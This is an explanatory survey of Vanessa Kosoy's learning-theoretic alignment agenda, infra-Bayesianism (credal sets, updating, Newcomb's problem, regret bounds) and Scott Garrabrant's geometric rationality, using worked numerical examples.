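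Kosoy conjectures more generally that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly shared evidence, will reach similar conclusions. She needs this conjecture because she defines an AI as aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, since it can start from the user's beliefs and add evidence. The argument is less secure if a crude copy of the user is enough to fool the AI. Kosoy suggests extending the agent detector to include crude copies, but she doesn't know whether this is necessary.

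It is also unclear whether humans are physicalist agents. Under the original theory, an agent could value running a program but never object to it, even if the program simulated someone in pain. In her review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the conflict between this "monotonicity principle" and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She has since proposed a modification that removes the principle. Another option is an AI that privileges the user's viewpoint instead of its own.

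The hardest part may be inferring values from an imperfect person. Kosoy expects the inference to be exact only in the limit where the user is already an ideal agent, which would leave the AI nothing to improve. For an ordinary person, mistakes about her values could cancel out the benefit of pursuing them more competently. Kosoy would give the AI more computing power than the user so that the benefit outweighs the mistakes, but nobody has shown that it would. The inferred values have to be right because the method doesn't fall back on corrigibility (accepting correction from people), which Kosoy considers too unnatural a concept to formalize easily.

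### How much of the program exists

Shallow Review's *Theory* describes the agenda's aim as a theory that covers both humans and the AIs we want, and counts six papers under it. Adding Kosoy's own updates gives roughly this picture:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient agents | A language for building environments from parts in which a computer can quickly find the best policy; a later way to account for computing time in a second language | A prior that is both realistic and fast to learn with |
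| Guarantees when no hypothesis is true | Proofs for repeated choices without lasting effects, extended in 2025 to a much broader class of decision problems | Efficient learning in rich environments that never reset |
| Traps and passwords | Definitions and sketched solutions | The proposed guarantees |
| Values beyond observation | A definition of rewards that depend on hidden facts, with examples | General conditions under which an agent can learn to pursue them |
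| Physicalism | A full definition, an application to quantum mechanics and a version without the monotonicity principle | A proof of the agreement conjecture |
| Recognizing agents | ADAM and its basic properties | A version that counts computing time, and a correct theorem about inferring utilities |
| Physicalist Superimitation | An informal specification | A formal model, an alignment proof and an implementation |

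The agenda is complete as a plan, in that each step leads to the next and Kosoy can say what would count as finishing it, but the theory is far from finished. Most of the proofs concern learning when no hypothesis is exactly true, and the alignment method needs several other parts that so far have only definitions. The parts may also be hard to combine, and Kosoy expects that researchers will still have to merge the separate lines of work into one theory even if each succeeds.

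In 2023 Kosoy planned to solve the foundational problems first, then develop the alignment method from an informal model into a toy model and finally a realistic one. Progress since then has been mostly on the foundations, including Hanna Gabor's new approach to bargaining between agents in 2024, which Kosoy considers the most promising direction for systems of several agents.

### Deep learning and the time available

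Most of the agenda's results concern idealized learners rather than the neural networks developers train. Kosoy replies that the two may be similar, since she thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. If they do, a theory of deep learning would be another way to find that prior. She gives this research lower priority because academics already do a lot of it, and because a breakthrough could make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to align it. The final system might or might not resemble a neural network. It might run formally verified code, or it might follow the theory only loosely, as long as its designers can argue convincingly that the differences don't matter.

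The learning-theoretic agenda assumes that intelligence has a simple mathematical core. Kosoy argued in 2018 that if intelligence were only a collection of unrelated tricks, trial and error in a prehistoric environment would probably not have produced people who could land on the moon. A commenter proposed a middle position, in which intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. He compared it to the human body, which handles most physical tasks without a simple core. Kosoy replied that a spine, jointed limbs and fingers are a simple core. But her 2018 argument counts only against completely unrelated tricks. If the commenter is right, a general theory might describe what intelligent agents achieve without explaining how a particular AI works inside.

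Kosoy's weakest answer is to the objection that the agenda may take too long. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that it would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time, since most of the work was still ahead. Her remedy was to recruit more people, because many of the open problems are separate enough to tackle in parallel.

AI systems that do research might also help. One reviewer of the 2023 article suggested that automated alignment researchers should work on exactly the problems Kosoy poses, though another thought that agendas that rely on such automation are a better way to reduce existential risk. Automation would help most where Kosoy has already stated a precise conjecture. Much of her alignment method isn't at that stage, and someone still has to decide whether a proposed definition captures what a person values.

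## Infra-Bayesianism, the agenda's main mathematical tool

Most of the proofs in Kosoy's agenda concern nonrealizability, where the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent can then make serious mistakes. Suppose a garden controller considers only two hypotheses, that it rains on 20 percent of days or on 80 percent, when it actually rains on 60 percent. After 60 wet days and 40 dry ones, the evidence favors 80 percent by 4<sup>20</sup> to 1, or about a trillion to one, so the controller is almost certain of a false hypothesis. It would pay 70 cents every morning for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and lose 10 cents a day on average.

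A 60 percent hypothesis would fix this case, but an agent smaller than its world, like Emmy, can't have an exact hypothesis about all of it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that works around people. The robot can learn fixed probabilities for its own movements, but people's behavior may depend in unpredictable ways on what it did before.

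Infra-Bayesianism allows incomplete hypotheses, such as "the chance of rain is between 50 and 70 percent each day, and may vary within that range for any reason". Such a hypothesis can be true and useful even if nobody could describe the weather in full. One of the agent's hypotheses still has to be true, so the theory greatly weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it.

### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

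A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the agent uses in place of a single one. The agent evaluates each action by its expected reward under the least favorable distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest. If κ is the credal set and *r*(*a*, *x*) is the reward for action *a* when the outcome is *x*, the rule is

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \min_{\nu\in\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[r(a,x)]$$

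An urn holds red and black balls, and the chance of drawing red is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. A ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red is worth 0.3, the lowest possible chance of red. A ticket on black is worth 0.4, because the chance of red may be as high as 0.6. Half a ticket on each pays 0.5 whichever color is drawn, so it is worth 0.5.

The two tickets are worth 0.35 on average, but the mixture is worth 0.5. A valuation is concave if a mixture of two bets is never worth less than the average of their separate values, and the worst-case rule always has this property. The mixture is worth more here because no single urn is worst for both tickets: the worst urn for red has few red balls, and the worst urn for black has many. With a single probability *p* of red, the mixture would be worth exactly the average, ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*). For the same reason, an agent using the worst-case rule gains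 by choosing a ticket by coin flip, which guarantees an expected 0.5, while a Bayesian never does strictly better by flipping a coin.

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), discusses the Ellsberg paradox, in which a bet pays $100 for correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 in an unknown mixture. Most people value a bet on either color less if the ball comes from the unknown urn. No single probability of drawing red from that urn explains this, because the values of the bets on red and black would have to add up to $100, as they do for the known urn. But if the probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and people value each bet by its worst case, either bet on the unknown urn is worth $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

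### Updating without abandoning a plan

Specifying how an agent should learn from evidence is harder. Updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the obvious method, can make the agent abandon a good plan for no reason.

Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent will find out and get a free bet on red or black, which pays 1 if it wins.

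| Plan if the ball isn't yellow | Pays 1 if the ball is | Worst-case value before the draw | Value after updating each distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black if it learns that the ball isn't yellow. But once it learns this, the chance of red could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, so the bet on black might be worthless, and the agent switches to red.

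What went wrong is that the update ignored the yellow ticket. An urn with few black balls is bad for the bet on black, but it has many yellow balls, so the ticket was likely to pay. The update rule that Kosoy and Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and the posts that followed keeps track of this. It turns each distribution into a pair (*m*, *b*). The scaled measure *m* keeps the original probabilities of the outcomes that are still possible, without scaling them back up to a total of 1. The constant *b* is the average amount the agent's plan would have earned from the outcomes that are now ruled out. The two extreme urns become:

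- No black balls: *m* gives 1/3 to red and 0 to black, and *b* is 2/3.
- No yellow balls: *m* gives 1/3 to red and 2/3 to black, and *b* is 0.

The bet on red is now worth 1 with the first urn and 1/3 with the second, so its worst case is 1/3. The bet on black is worth 2/3 with both, so the agent sticks to its plan.

An infradistribution is a convex set of such pairs that also meets some technical conditions. The value of a payoff function *f*, which gives each outcome a payoff between 0 and 1, is

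$$h(f)=\min_{(m,b)}\,[\,m(f)+b\,]$$

where *m*(*f*) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by *m*. As nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* puts it, infradistributions generalize credal sets, which in turn generalize probability distributions. In a credal set, every *m* adds up to 1 and every *b* is 0.

Equivalently, we can describe an infradistribution by the functional *h* alone. This functional must be concave, never fall when a payoff rises, and have limited steepness. It must also give 0 to a payoff that is always 0 and 1 to a payoff that is always 1. To recover the set from *h*, we take every pair (*m*, *b*) for which *m*(*f*) + *b* is at least *h*(*f*) for all *f*. This works for the same reason that a dome is determined by the planes that touch it from above.

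The functional gives a compact formula for the update. Let *L* be the event the agent has observed and *g* the payoff its plan would have earned otherwise, and write *f<sub>L</sub>g* for the payoff that equals *f* if *L* happens and *g* if it doesn't. Then

$$h(f\mid L,g)=\frac{h(f_L\,g)-h(0_L\,g)}{h(1_L\,g)-h(0_L\,g)}$$

The subtraction and division only restore the scale from 0 to 1. They are the same for every *f*, so the agent ranks its options after the observation as it ranked the corresponding plans before. If *h* comes from a single distribution, *g* cancels out and the formula is Bayes' rule. Otherwise the agent has to remember what it would have earned in situations that never arose. For example, without the yellow ticket it would have planned to bet on red, and would still do so after the update.

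### Newcomb's problem as two ordinary environments

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The problem doesn't fit the usual definition of an environment, which can respond to the agent's past actions but not to the policy behind them.

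Kosoy and Appel use a credal set of two environments instead, one for each prediction. The contents of the opaque box are fixed in both. They then add a fictional reward, called Nirvana, that is better than anything real and that the agent receives if it contradicts the prediction:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
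| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Nirvana never actually happens, but it makes the worst-case rule disregard any environment in which the prediction is wrong.

An agent that gave wrong predictions a probability of zero would make the same choice. The update rule matters more when the agent learns something before it acts. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, while refusing earns nothing. After seeing tails, an ordinary Bayesian refuses, because paying would only lose $100. An infra-Bayesian agent still pays, because the constant *b* includes what its policy would have earned on heads. This is why Kosoy and Appel say their theory leads naturally to an implementation of updateless decision theory,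 in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything.

The method can fail when the agent has no opportunity to prove a prediction wrong. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to see the million and leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor expects the agent to take both, the large box is empty, and an agent that would have left the $1,000 can't show that the prediction was wrong. It therefore never reaches Nirvana in that environment, and its worst case is $1,000. The problem disappears if the predictor sometimes fills the box regardless of its prediction. Even a tiny chance of this is enough if Nirvana is infinitely good.

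### Physicalism without a privileged observer

AIXI can use a law of physics only with extra rules that locate AIXI in the universe and determine what it observes. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* replaces these rules with the bridge transform, which identifies the programs the universe is running. In this framework, hypotheses about physics and computation are infradistributions, and different hypotheses can use different kinds of physical state.

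Roughly, the universe is running a program if a different output would have required different physical facts. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether some program outputs 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, a lamp is lit if the output is 1 and dark if it is 0. The lamp reveals the output, so by the transform, the program is running. Under another, the lamp is dark either way. Nothing physical depends on the output, so there is no guarantee that the program is running.

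The test works only if the agent is genuinely uncertain about the output, which is why the theory requires credal sets. If the agent were certain that the output is 0, it could not compare the lamp in the two cases. With ordinary probability distributions, the transform implies that almost every program is always running.

The agent can use the same test to find itself, as Physicalist Superimitation requires. When it receives an input, such as a camera image of a flowerbed, it learns that the universe is running its program with that input. This is a fact about the universe like any other, and it holds regardless of where the program runs or how many copies there are. The agent's goals are also about which programs run and what they output.

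The transform can guarantee that a program is running but never that it isn't. An agent that objected to some program would therefore always have to assume the worst case, in which the program runs whatever the agent does, and would have no reason to try to prevent it. This leads to the monotonicity principle, under which the agent could prefer a world without a simulation of someone in pain only if something it values more would run instead.

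Most people would reject this. In a later review, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew required ["biting a strange philosophical bullet"]. She still considered *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* her best guess about how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it, and about the type of mind that sufficiently advanced agents converge on. Her newer version of the theory drops the principle, which makes the objection less serious but also shows that the original formalism was not yet right.

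### What the learning theorems prove

The learning theorems use a weaker form of regret than usual. They compare the agent's reward with the most it could have guaranteed had it known the true credal sets, whereas the usual form compares it with the most the agent could have earned against what actually happened. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, in some environments with lasting states, the usual form of regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

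Kosoy's thesis covers repeated choices without lasting effects, known as bandit problems. Each action has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes. In one example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a city where residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips. They divide these unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. The algorithm can learn the total but not the split, so it looks for settings that keep waiting times low for any split.

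Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence and acts on the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome can rule out a substantial part of the set, then discards the hypotheses that don't fit. The agent does well if its optimism was justified and learns something if it wasn't. The number of actions doesn't matter and can be infinite. However, the credal sets have to be defined by equations, such as one that fixes the total number of trips. With inequalities, learning can be extremely slow even if there are few unknowns. In a 21-dimensional version of one of Kosoy's examples, regret over *N* rounds grows at least about as fast as *N*<sup>0.9</sup>.

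Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 to decisions with almost any convex credal sets, including choosing a whole policy for a multi-step episode. Their algorithm uses a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the market's forecasts keep violating that hypothesis. Another bettor makes money if the forecasts predict more reward than the agent receives. This second kind of bettor is needed because a forecast can fit a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, if an action is guaranteed to earn at least 0.7 and always earns 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 never violates the guarantee. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same, so no bettor can profit forever and the errors must stay small.

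*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies prediction without actions or probabilities. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible labels for each case, and the learner predicts a set of labels. The prediction is correct if it contains the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis forbids. For instance, a learner might predict which symbols can come next in a computer program without guessing which one the programmer will type.

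Kosoy proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best learner can be forced to make over *N* rounds either stays constant, grows like √*N* or equals *N*. To see how √*N* can arise, suppose a controller monitors a huge number of valves. Any valve may report "open" or "shut", except for one faulty valve that can only report "open". For each valve, the controller can predict both reports until it has seen √*N* reports of "open" and none of "shut", and then predict only "open" until the valve reports "shut". It makes at most √*N* mistakes on the faulty valve by being too vague. It makes at most one mistake on any other valve by being too confident, and at most √*N* valves can report often enough for this to happen. Over 10,000 rounds, that is at most 200 mistakes.

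The bounds below also leave out logarithmic factors:

| Setting | Bound | Efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise bandits, 2024 | (*R*/*S*) · *D<sub>Z</sub>*² · *D<sub>W</sub>*<sup>5/6</sup> · √*N*, plus a term that barely grows with *N* | Not studied |
| The same bandits, 2025 | (*R*/*S*) · *D<sub>Z</sub>* · √(*D<sub>W</sub>N*) | No |
| Episodes with a finite number of states, 2025 | *H* · √(*n*³*kT*) | No |
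| Ambiguous online learning, 2025 | Constant, √*N* or *N* mistakes | None given |

For the bandits, *D<sub>Z</sub>* is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly the number of unknown parameters, and *D<sub>W</sub>* is the number of independent equations that define each credal set. *S* measures the angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the possible outcomes, and learning is harder if the two barely touch. *R* depends on how the hypotheses are parametrized. Kosoy proves that *D<sub>Z</sub>*, *R* and *S* must appear in any bound of this kind, but she doesn't know whether *D<sub>W</sub>* must. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the *D<sub>W</sub>*<sup>5/6</sup> in her 2024 bound improves to about √*D<sub>W</sub>*. If the hypotheses are also separated by a clear gap, regret grows only logarithmically with *N*.

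*H* is the length of each episode, *n* the number of states, *k* the number of actions and *T* the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew like *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, while the new one grows like √*T*. Over a million episodes, these factors are 10,000 and 1,000, though the other factors also differ and the new bound adds a limit on the total reward per episode. Everything except what the agent has learned resets between episodes, so the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible mistakes that worry Kosoy elsewhere.

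In ambiguous online learning, the bound depends on how long an adversary can force mistakes by choosing cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. Kosoy measures this with two versions of the standard Littlestone dimension. One gives the exact number of mistakes when that number stays constant, and the other helps determine the coefficient of √*N*. The theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, and her early attempts to drop this assumption suggested that the classical methods wouldn't work without it.

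### Caution and computing time

An infra-Bayesian agent can spread ordinary probabilities over many incomplete hypotheses and apply the worst-case rule only within each one. This answers a natural objection to the rule, which is that the worst case is nearly always terrible and it would be absurd to plan every action around, say, the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds. If one hypothesis puts that chance below one in a million and keeps fitting the evidence, the agent comes to rely on it. The agent therefore stays pessimistic only about things it can't learn.

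Appel and Kosoy base a version of this reply on a theorem. Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the most favorable one guarantees. For example, if the chance of red is always 0.5, then "between 0.3 and 0.6" and "exactly 0.5" are both true, and the agent will eventually bet about as well as if it had known the chance was exactly 0.5.

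This answers the objection about strokes, but caution can still make the agent miss a certain profit. Suppose the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.6, the only other outcome is black, and nothing more can be learned. Someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 on red for 0.35, and it refuses because the ticket's worst-case expected value is 0.3. It then gets an unexpected offer of a ticket that pays 1 on black for 0.45, and refuses because that ticket's worst-case expected value is 0.4. Together the tickets would have cost 0.80 and paid 1 for certain. A Bayesian with any single probability for red would have bought at least one of them. An infra-Bayesian agent that expected both offers would have bought both, so the problem arises only with opportunities the agent doesn't foresee.

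The lack of practical algorithms is a more serious weakness. None of the bounds in the table has an algorithm known to run in a reasonable time, because they cover only how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve √*T* regret in their episodic setting. Such an algorithm exists for a similar game, but it requires the learner to see its opponent's actions. This requirement makes little sense if the "opponent" stands for everything the agent can't predict, such as the reasons people choose the beach over the cinema.

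Supporters can reply that Bayesian reasoning is also intractable in general and still helps people understand systems that only approximate it. That is a fair defense of infra-Bayesianism as a theory of ideal agents. But Kosoy also wants to use it to design an AI, which requires finding fast algorithms for much richer environments than the ones in these theorems. In related work on prediction, *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) also uses hypotheses that allow several labels to predict sequences of symbols, though its learner has to commit to a single label each time.

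## Geometric rationality

An infra-Bayesian agent can strictly prefer a coin flip between two bets to either bet alone. Scott Garrabrant arrived at the same kind of preference from a much simpler starting point, a different way of taking averages. He presented the idea in eight LessWrong posts between 21 November and 21 December 2022. He had delayed them in the hope of developing a better theoretical grounding, but stopped waiting when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and people in the effective altruism movement wanted guidance. His summary, *Geometric Rationality* (2022), therefore describes "a cluster of techniques and behaviors" rather than a set of axioms.

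### Averaging by multiplication

To find the geometric expectation of a quantity, raise each possible value to the power of its probability and multiply the results:

$$\mathbb{G}[f]=\prod_x f(x)^{P(x)}=\exp\Big(\sum_x P(x)\ln f(x)\Big)$$

An even chance of 4 or 9 has a geometric expectation of √4 × √9 = 6, while the ordinary average is 6.5. The geometric expectation also equals the exponential of the expected logarithm, because a logarithm turns products into sums and powers into multiples. The exponential function always increases, so the action with the highest expected logarithm also has the highest geometric expectation.

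Expected logarithms come up often in the theory of betting, bargaining and forecasting. In *The Geometric Expectation* (2022), Garrabrant suggests that this seems mysterious only because people are used to thinking additively. He also prefers the geometric form because its units make sense. The geometric expectation of wealth is in dollars, whereas it is hard to say what a "log dollar" is.

### The Kelly bet

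Suppose a bettor knows that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and can bet any fraction of her wealth on it at even odds. If she bets a fraction *f* on heads, each round multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* or 1 − *f*, so the geometric expectation of the multiplier is (1 + *f*)<sup>0.6</sup>(1 − *f*)<sup>0.4</sup>. This is highest when *f* is 0.2.

| Stake | Average wealth after one round | Geometric expectation |
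|---|---|---|
| $10 | $102 | $101.52 |
| $20 | $104 | $102.03 |
| $40 | $108 | $99.76 |
| $100 | $120 | $0 |

Staking 20 percent each time makes her wealth grow by about 2 percent a round. If she gets six heads and four tails in ten rounds, she ends up with $122. If she always stakes everything, her average wealth after ten rounds is $619, but only because she has a 0.6 percent chance of winning every time and ending up with $102,400, and otherwise she loses everything.

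Kelly betting is the strategy that maximizes the geometric expectation of wealth. The usual argument for it is that over enough rounds, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone using a different strategy. Garrabrant accepts this argument but adds another, based on fairness. Consider a bettor with $100 who can bet at even odds on a coin she believes has a 60% chance of landing heads. He treats the version of her who will see heads as the owner of $60 and the version who will see tails as the owner of $40. Each stakes all of her money on the outcome she will see. The two bets cancel except for $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet. Staking the full $100 on heads would take $40 from the version who sees tails.

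This way of betting gives the same result however we group the bettors. Suppose a second bettor, also with $100, thinks the chance of tails is 90 percent. She stakes $80 on tails, so the pair's net bet is $60 on tails. A single person with $200 who considered their two views equally likely to be right would put the chance of tails at 65 percent and also stake $60 on tails. If everyone instead staked everything on the side they thought more likely, the pair's bets would cancel, but the single bettor would stake $200 on tails.

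If the coin lands heads, the first bettor is left with $120 and the second with $20, a ratio of 6 to 1. If each bettor is treated as a hypothesis and their money as its probability, Bayes' rule produces the same 6 to 1 shift, because the first bettor gave heads a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.1.

The argument from ownership needs an extra step if the bookmaker takes a cut. Suppose a winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If both versions of the first bettor still stake everything, she ends up with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. Betting against herself wastes money, so Garrabrant has the two versions bargain over what they would save by stopping. The result is a single bet of $17.89 on heads, which leaves her with $117 after heads, as before, and $82.11 after tails.

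### The same average in bargaining, exploring and updating

Garrabrant finds this pattern in Bayesian updating, Nash bargaining (a rule for choosing a joint plan), and Thompson sampling (a rule for trying out actions whose value is uncertain).

| Method | What is averaged | Over what uncertainty | Result with an ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly betting | Wealth | How the bet turns out | Stake everything on any favorable bet |
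| Nash bargaining | A person's expected utility | Which person you are | One person may get everything |
| Thompson sampling | The chance of taking the action that is best under a hypothesis | Which hypothesis is true | Always take the action most likely to be best |
| Bayesian updating | The new probability of a possible world | Which world is real, by the old probabilities | Become certain of the likeliest remaining world |

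Nash bargaining addresses the problem that utilities have no natural unit. Suppose a gardener and her neighbor are dividing a flowerbed. The whole bed is worth 10 points to the gardener and 1 point to the neighbor, with smaller shares worth proportionally less. Maximizing the total would give the gardener everything. Making the worse-off person as well off as possible would give the neighbor ten elevenths. Both answers depend on the arbitrary choice of units. Nash bargaining maximizes the product of their utilities, which gives each person half, and multiplying either person's scores by a constant doesn't change this.

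Garrabrant sketches a proof that the Nash solution also reconciles the two rival principles whenever some plan gives everyone more than their zero point. The proof rescales the utilities so that everyone gets exactly 1 under the Nash solution. Near 1, a logarithm changes at the same rate as the number itself, so if another plan had a higher average utility, mixing a little of it into the Nash solution would raise the average logarithm. That is impossible, because the Nash solution already maximizes the average logarithm. Since the average utility can't exceed 1, nobody can get more than 1 unless someone else gets less than 1. On this scale, the Nash solution maximizes both the average and the minimum utility.

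As an example of Thompson sampling, suppose a garden controller thinks there is a 70 percent chance that morning is the best time to water and a 30 percent chance that evening is. If it waters in the morning with probability *p*, the geometric expectation in the table is *p*<sup>0.7</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>0.3</sup>, which is highest when *p* is 0.7. A controller that maximizes this expectation waters in the evening 30 percent of the time, so it keeps learning about evening watering. The ordinary average, 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), is highest when *p* is 1, so a controller that maximized it would never try the evening unless its beliefs changed for some other reason.

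In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022), Garrabrant argues that a similar voting scheme offers some protection against Pascal's mugging, in which a very unlikely promise of an enormous reward dominates a decision. The scheme gives each hypothesis votes in proportion to its probability, regardless of how much utility is at stake. But ignoring the stakes can also be dangerous, and the nuclear war example that Kosoy's critic raised applies directly to pure Thompson sampling.

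It is also unclear how much the geometric interpretation explains. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) note that Thompson sampling is popular and performs well, but that exactly how it balances exploring and exploiting "remains a mystery", and they propose their own explanation. Garrabrant's derivation produces the right probabilities, but by itself it doesn't show that choosing actions with those probabilities is a good way to learn.

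As an example of Bayesian updating, suppose the controller assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a dry day, 0.3 to drizzle and 0.2 to a storm, then learns that there won't be a storm. It chooses new probabilities to maximize dry<sup>0.5</sup> × drizzle<sup>0.3</sup> × storm<sup>0.2</sup>. Setting the storm's probability to 0 makes this product 0 regardless of the other two, so Garrabrant gives the storm a tiny probability and lets it shrink toward 0. The probabilities of a dry day and drizzle then approach 0.625 and 0.375, as Bayes' rule requires. He lists this example as only "arguably" an instance of geometric rationality, and the need for a limit is one reason to be cautious about it.

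### Preferring a lottery to both of its outcomes

Kelly betting doesn't violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because a Kelly bettor maximizes the expected value of an ordinary utility function, the logarithm of her wealth. Nash bargaining does violate them. In an old example by Wei Dai, one AI wants to turn at least 60 percent of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 60 percent of it into staples. Each assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure. If they merge into one agent that ranks plans by the product of the two expected utilities, the options look like this:

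| Plan | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Make staples | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip a fair coin to decide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The merged agent is indifferent between paperclips and staples but strictly prefers a coin flip between them to either one. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that if paperclips and staples are equally good, replacing a certainty of staples with the coin flip should make no difference. An agent that maximized the sum of the two utilities would satisfy the axiom, but it would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would have no reason to agree to the merger.

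Garrabrant's general model gives an agent a probability distribution *P* over several utility functions *U*. The agent considers lottery *M* at least as good as lottery *L* if and only if

$$\mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{O\sim L}[U(O)]\ \le\ \mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{O\sim M}[U(O)]$$

The inner average, over outcomes *O*, is arithmetic, and only the average across utility functions is geometric. An agent with just one utility function is therefore an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

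To defend giving up independence, Garrabrant describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is also an 80 percent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which they would accept. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
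| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Without the California job, the couple would choose Boston, because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 1. But suppose they choose a backup plan before they know about the job. With Atlanta as the backup, Alice's expected utility is 2.2 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of 18.04. With Boston, the product is 2 × 8.8 = 17.6, so they choose Atlanta. Bob is already likely to get what he wants, so it is fair for Alice to get her way in the remaining cases.

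A standard objection is that an outsider could exploit them by offering, once the job falls through, to let them switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse. They would stick to the plan they chose in advance, taking into account how well Bob would have done in California, much as an infra-Bayesian agent considers what it would have earned in situations that never arose. Even if they hadn't considered a backup beforehand, they could ask what they would have agreed to and do that. He thinks an individual can sensibly treat her own conflicting preferences the same way.

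One commenter objected that Alice and Bob could both do better if Bob compensated Alice. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximize the sum of their utilities if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for easy compensation. The commenter also argued that a couple has a procedure for making decisions rather than preferences, and that the economist John Harsanyi had proved in the 1950s that only a weighted sum of utilities preserves individual rationality at the group level. Garrabrant asked why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't, which is a reasonable question if people are made of competing parts. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence, which is the point in dispute.

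Another commenter suggested treating "Atlanta after losing the California job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes. The couple could then maximize ordinary expected utility. This works for the example, but it makes independence much easier to satisfy in general, since any apparent violation might just mean that the outcomes need finer descriptions.

### Where to put the zero

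A geometric expectation is a product, so if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that a quantity will be 0, its geometric expectation is 0. Negative values are worse, because two losses multiply to a positive number and might look like a gain.

Garrabrant answers by averaging only "natural features" such as wealth, which have an obvious zero and can't fall below it. For Nash bargaining, the zero is what each party would get without an agreement, and the parties discard any plan that leaves someone below that. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), a reconstruction of the sequence by another LessWrong writer, finds this unsatisfying as a foundation because discarding those plans requires an extra rule, and even someone's stock of dollars or coconuts can shrink over time.

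Another commenter proposed adding a constant to make every utility positive, which is possible if utilities are bounded. But the choice of constant can change the decision. For example, a guaranteed utility of 1 beats an even chance of 0 or 4, because the gamble's geometric expectation is 0. If 1 is added to every utility, the gamble is better, with a geometric expectation of √(1 × 5) ≈ 2.24 against 2 for the guaranteed option.

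For money, a sensible rule is to take the geometric average of total wealth, not of the prize. If only the prize is averaged, an even chance of one cent or $100 has a geometric expectation of only $1. For someone who already has $1,000, the same gamble raises the geometric expectation of her wealth to $1,048.81, so it is worth nearly $49 to her. Nobody has offered an equally clear rule for utilities in general.

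### Which average to use where

Garrabrant would use ordinary averages inside a group whose members don't need protection from each other, and geometric averages between groups. If the groups are too small, he warns, the agent may divide its actions in proportion to utilities and never really maximize anything. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* gives the example of an agent with ten parts that each want a different resource. If every action produces only one resource, the agent may pick among the ten actions at random.

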